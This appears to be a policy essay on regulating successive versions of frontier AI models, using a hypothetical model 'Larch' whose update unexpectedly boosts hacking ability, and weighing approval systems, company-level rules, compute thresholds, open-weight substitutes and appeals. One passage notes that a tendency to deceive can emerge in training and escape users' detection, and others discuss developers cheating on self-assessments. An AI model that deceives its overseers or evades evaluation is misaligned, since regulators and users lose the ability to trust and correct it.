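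Salvador replies that the agency does not need a number for every risk. It could instead require developers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and it could also repeat experiments chosen in secret. A company caught cheating would face slower reviews of its next models, a serious penalty when each model goes out of date so quickly. This reply addresses cheating well but unknown dangers less well, and Salvador concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements. A hacking test already exists for version 3, but an update could just as easily improve an ability that nobody had thought to test.

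Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think American courts would accept an approval system if Congress created it. They expect the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to cover a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. One precedent is a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. By their account, an appeals court did not treat code that only instructs a machine as speech, though that ruling does not bind other courts. Even if courts did protect models as speech, Mark and Scher think an approval system could survive because its procedures would give developers enough legal safeguards. They consider federal agencies' slow rulemaking procedures a bigger obstacle.

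### One entry for a family

Under the European Union's lifecycle rule, version 3 is still the same model as version 1 and needs no new notice. An authority could keep that broad definition of a model and add a change plan like those the FDA approves for medical devices. The entry would cover every version of Larch that scores below 40% on the hacking test. The developer would have to run the test before releasing version 3, and that version's score would block its release. Harmless updates could go out the same day, so customers would avoid most of the waiting that separate reviews cause.

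A plan's obvious weakness is that it covers only the abilities its writers thought of. Usama and Qadir's experiments suggest that developers are poor at predicting what an update will change. A plan can allow for this by requiring a broad set of tests on every version and stopping the release after any large unexplained rise in scores. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat every six weeks, but tests that need biologists or professional hackers are too expensive to run that often.

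The developer would also be assessing its own versions. To discourage cheating, the authority could test some versions itself, chosen at random. If each version had a one-in-five chance of being checked, a developer that released nine versions in a year and cheated on all of them would have an 87% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8⁹).

### Rules for the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover companies instead of models. In their example, it applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They doubt that a law can define a "new model" when developers constantly retrain and combine old ones. A strict definition would require a report for every small tweak, while a loose one could miss important changes.

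A covered company would instead report regularly on whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It would also have to report any major decision likely to make a model substantially more capable, whether or not it called the result a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a bank's failures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. A list that judged each model separately would also miss dangers that come from combining models. For example, a company might have a very capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

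Their system would be slow to catch version 3, because the company expected only better spreadsheets and had no reason to report the release in advance. If reports were due every three months, version 5 could be out before the authority heard about the hacking score. Lawmakers could require a test of every version, but then they would again have to define what counts as a version. They could avoid this by requiring the company to test whatever it is offering on a fixed day each week.

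A regulator that oversees companies could also have the power to act against a single model. Wills, quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, suggests letting supervisors "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a model's deployment. With that power, a regulator could withdraw version 3 of a model without having approved versions 1 and 2.

Regulating companies also gives developers less reason to avoid testing for dangers. If a score above 40% on the hacking test put Larch on a duty list, its developer would have a reason not to run the test. A company that the law already covers has less to lose by running it, though it still has to report an unwelcome result.

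The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. A law that only made companies follow procedures they could rewrite would therefore achieve little. ARI wants enforceable outside standards, which a law regulating companies could include.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but think courts and regulators could deal with this as they do in banking, by looking at who controls the whole group. They admit that they have no very good way to regulate dangerous models from companies that spend too little to be covered, but suggest making hospitals, power grids and other critical systems harder to attack.

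In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a rule that applies to companies rather than models. Developers would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. The update to Larch took so little computing that it would hardly affect the figures. The proposal is meant to slow the whole field, and they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year.

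### Approval of uses

A government could approve uses of models instead of the models themselves, as Utah does with acne prescriptions. A hospital that used Larch to write up patients' notes would need approval for that use. The health regulator would have little reason to test version 3 for hacking, which is irrelevant to that use. Criminals would not apply for approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive can develop during training, and that a model's users are poorly placed to detect it.

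Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that rules on uses can cost more than rules on models, because they affect far more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. Businesses above a certain size would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect a consumer's access to jobs, credit or other important services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that, on their reading, advertising a job on social media might have required the paperwork.

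Approving uses makes more sense for narrow tasks. A regulator can test an entire prescribing system, including its tools and the doctors who supervise it, while testing only the underlying model would leave out much of that. Approving uses would work better alongside controls on dangerous abilities than in place of them.

### Thresholds and their limits

A threshold avoids arguments over names. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the main reasons for using a training compute threshold: for a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with ability, officials can measure and verify it fairly easily, and small developers are automatically exempt because large training runs are expensive. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can anticipate large training runs and roughly predict how capable the resulting models will be, but found growing evidence that developers were relying less on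 ever-larger pre-training.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes post-training, though a commenter there points out that Mythos and Fable may still have used more. Even so, a rule set at 10^26, the figure in Salvador's plan and in the abandoned American entry for model weights, would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. The lower European threshold would have covered more of them.

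Thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Salvador cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below even the European threshold. If a threshold stayed the same, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below it, but lowering it would bring in many more developers.

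Version 3 of Larch raises total training compute only from 6 × 10^25 to 6.006 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so a compute threshold would not capture the jump in hacking ability. Larch is already above the European threshold, so its developer's existing duties under the AI Act continue.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies to do more of the later training. If the spreadsheet update came entirely from later training, version 3 would have the same pretraining loss as version 1.

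Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify which models to examine more closely, and that lawmakers can update it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to keep an up-to-date definition based on models' dangerous abilities. Such a definition would cover version 3, but only after someone had tested that version.

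### Open-weight substitutes

Restricting Larch would achieve less if people could soon download a similar model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the 93-day gap held, an open-weight model as good overall as version 3 would appear about three months after version 3 was released. An American authority could order Amazon to hold back a model, but it could not order Moonshot, Kimi's Chinese developer, to do so.

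The gap may be wider for hacking. In October, Barry based the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed.

Even a few months could help, because hospitals and software companies could use version 3 to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers got a similar model. That argument favors a short restriction with access for defenders, like the limited return of Mythos in June, over a permanent one. A list could also stop companies from offering an unlisted open-weight model as a commercial service, but it would not stop people from running downloaded copies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

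### Favouritism, capture, secrecy and appeal

Naming products makes it easier for officials to favour one company over another. In June, the Commerce Department's letters restricted Anthropic's models but not rival models that found the same vulnerabilities. General rules reduce this risk but don't remove it, because lawmakers can set a spending or compute threshold that spares a favoured company. If officials name models and publish their reasons, rivals can at least see when two similar models were treated differently.

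Companies can also gain too much influence over the authority that keeps the list. Under a proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, a self-regulatory organisation would set the rules. The industry would run this body under government supervision. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. According to the proposal, careful design can prevent both capture and stifling rules. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers this way, as a framework that keeps pace with its industry and draws on its expertise. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, while an AI version might have fewer than ten, each with a large say over the rules for its direct competitors.

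*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Ball's alternative, in which the government licenses private regulators and reviews their licences periodically. A lax regulator could lose its licence at a review, but only if officials noticed that it was lax.

Secrecy makes favouritism and regulatory capture harder to detect. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". The White House denies that releases need its permission. Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, but they could publish the pass mark, the decision and who made it. If publishing the pass mark would help developers cheat, a court could review it in private.

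A developer's right of appeal depends partly on what a list entry entitles it to. Under the US Constitution, officials generally have to give notice and a hearing before taking away a legal entitlement. Mark and Scher therefore want lawmakers to specify what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. If an entry covers the whole Larch family, blocking version 3 may take away a right the developer already has. If each version needs its own entry, the developer has only applied for the right to release version 3 and may have a weaker claim to a hearing.

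An ordinary appeal would often take longer than the six weeks in which version 3 is current. A ruling could still matter for later versions if officials would otherwise reject them for the same reason. In urgent cases, a judge could hear the appeal within days while vetted customers kept access. But a developer that needs approval again in six weeks may not want to sue the agency that grants it.
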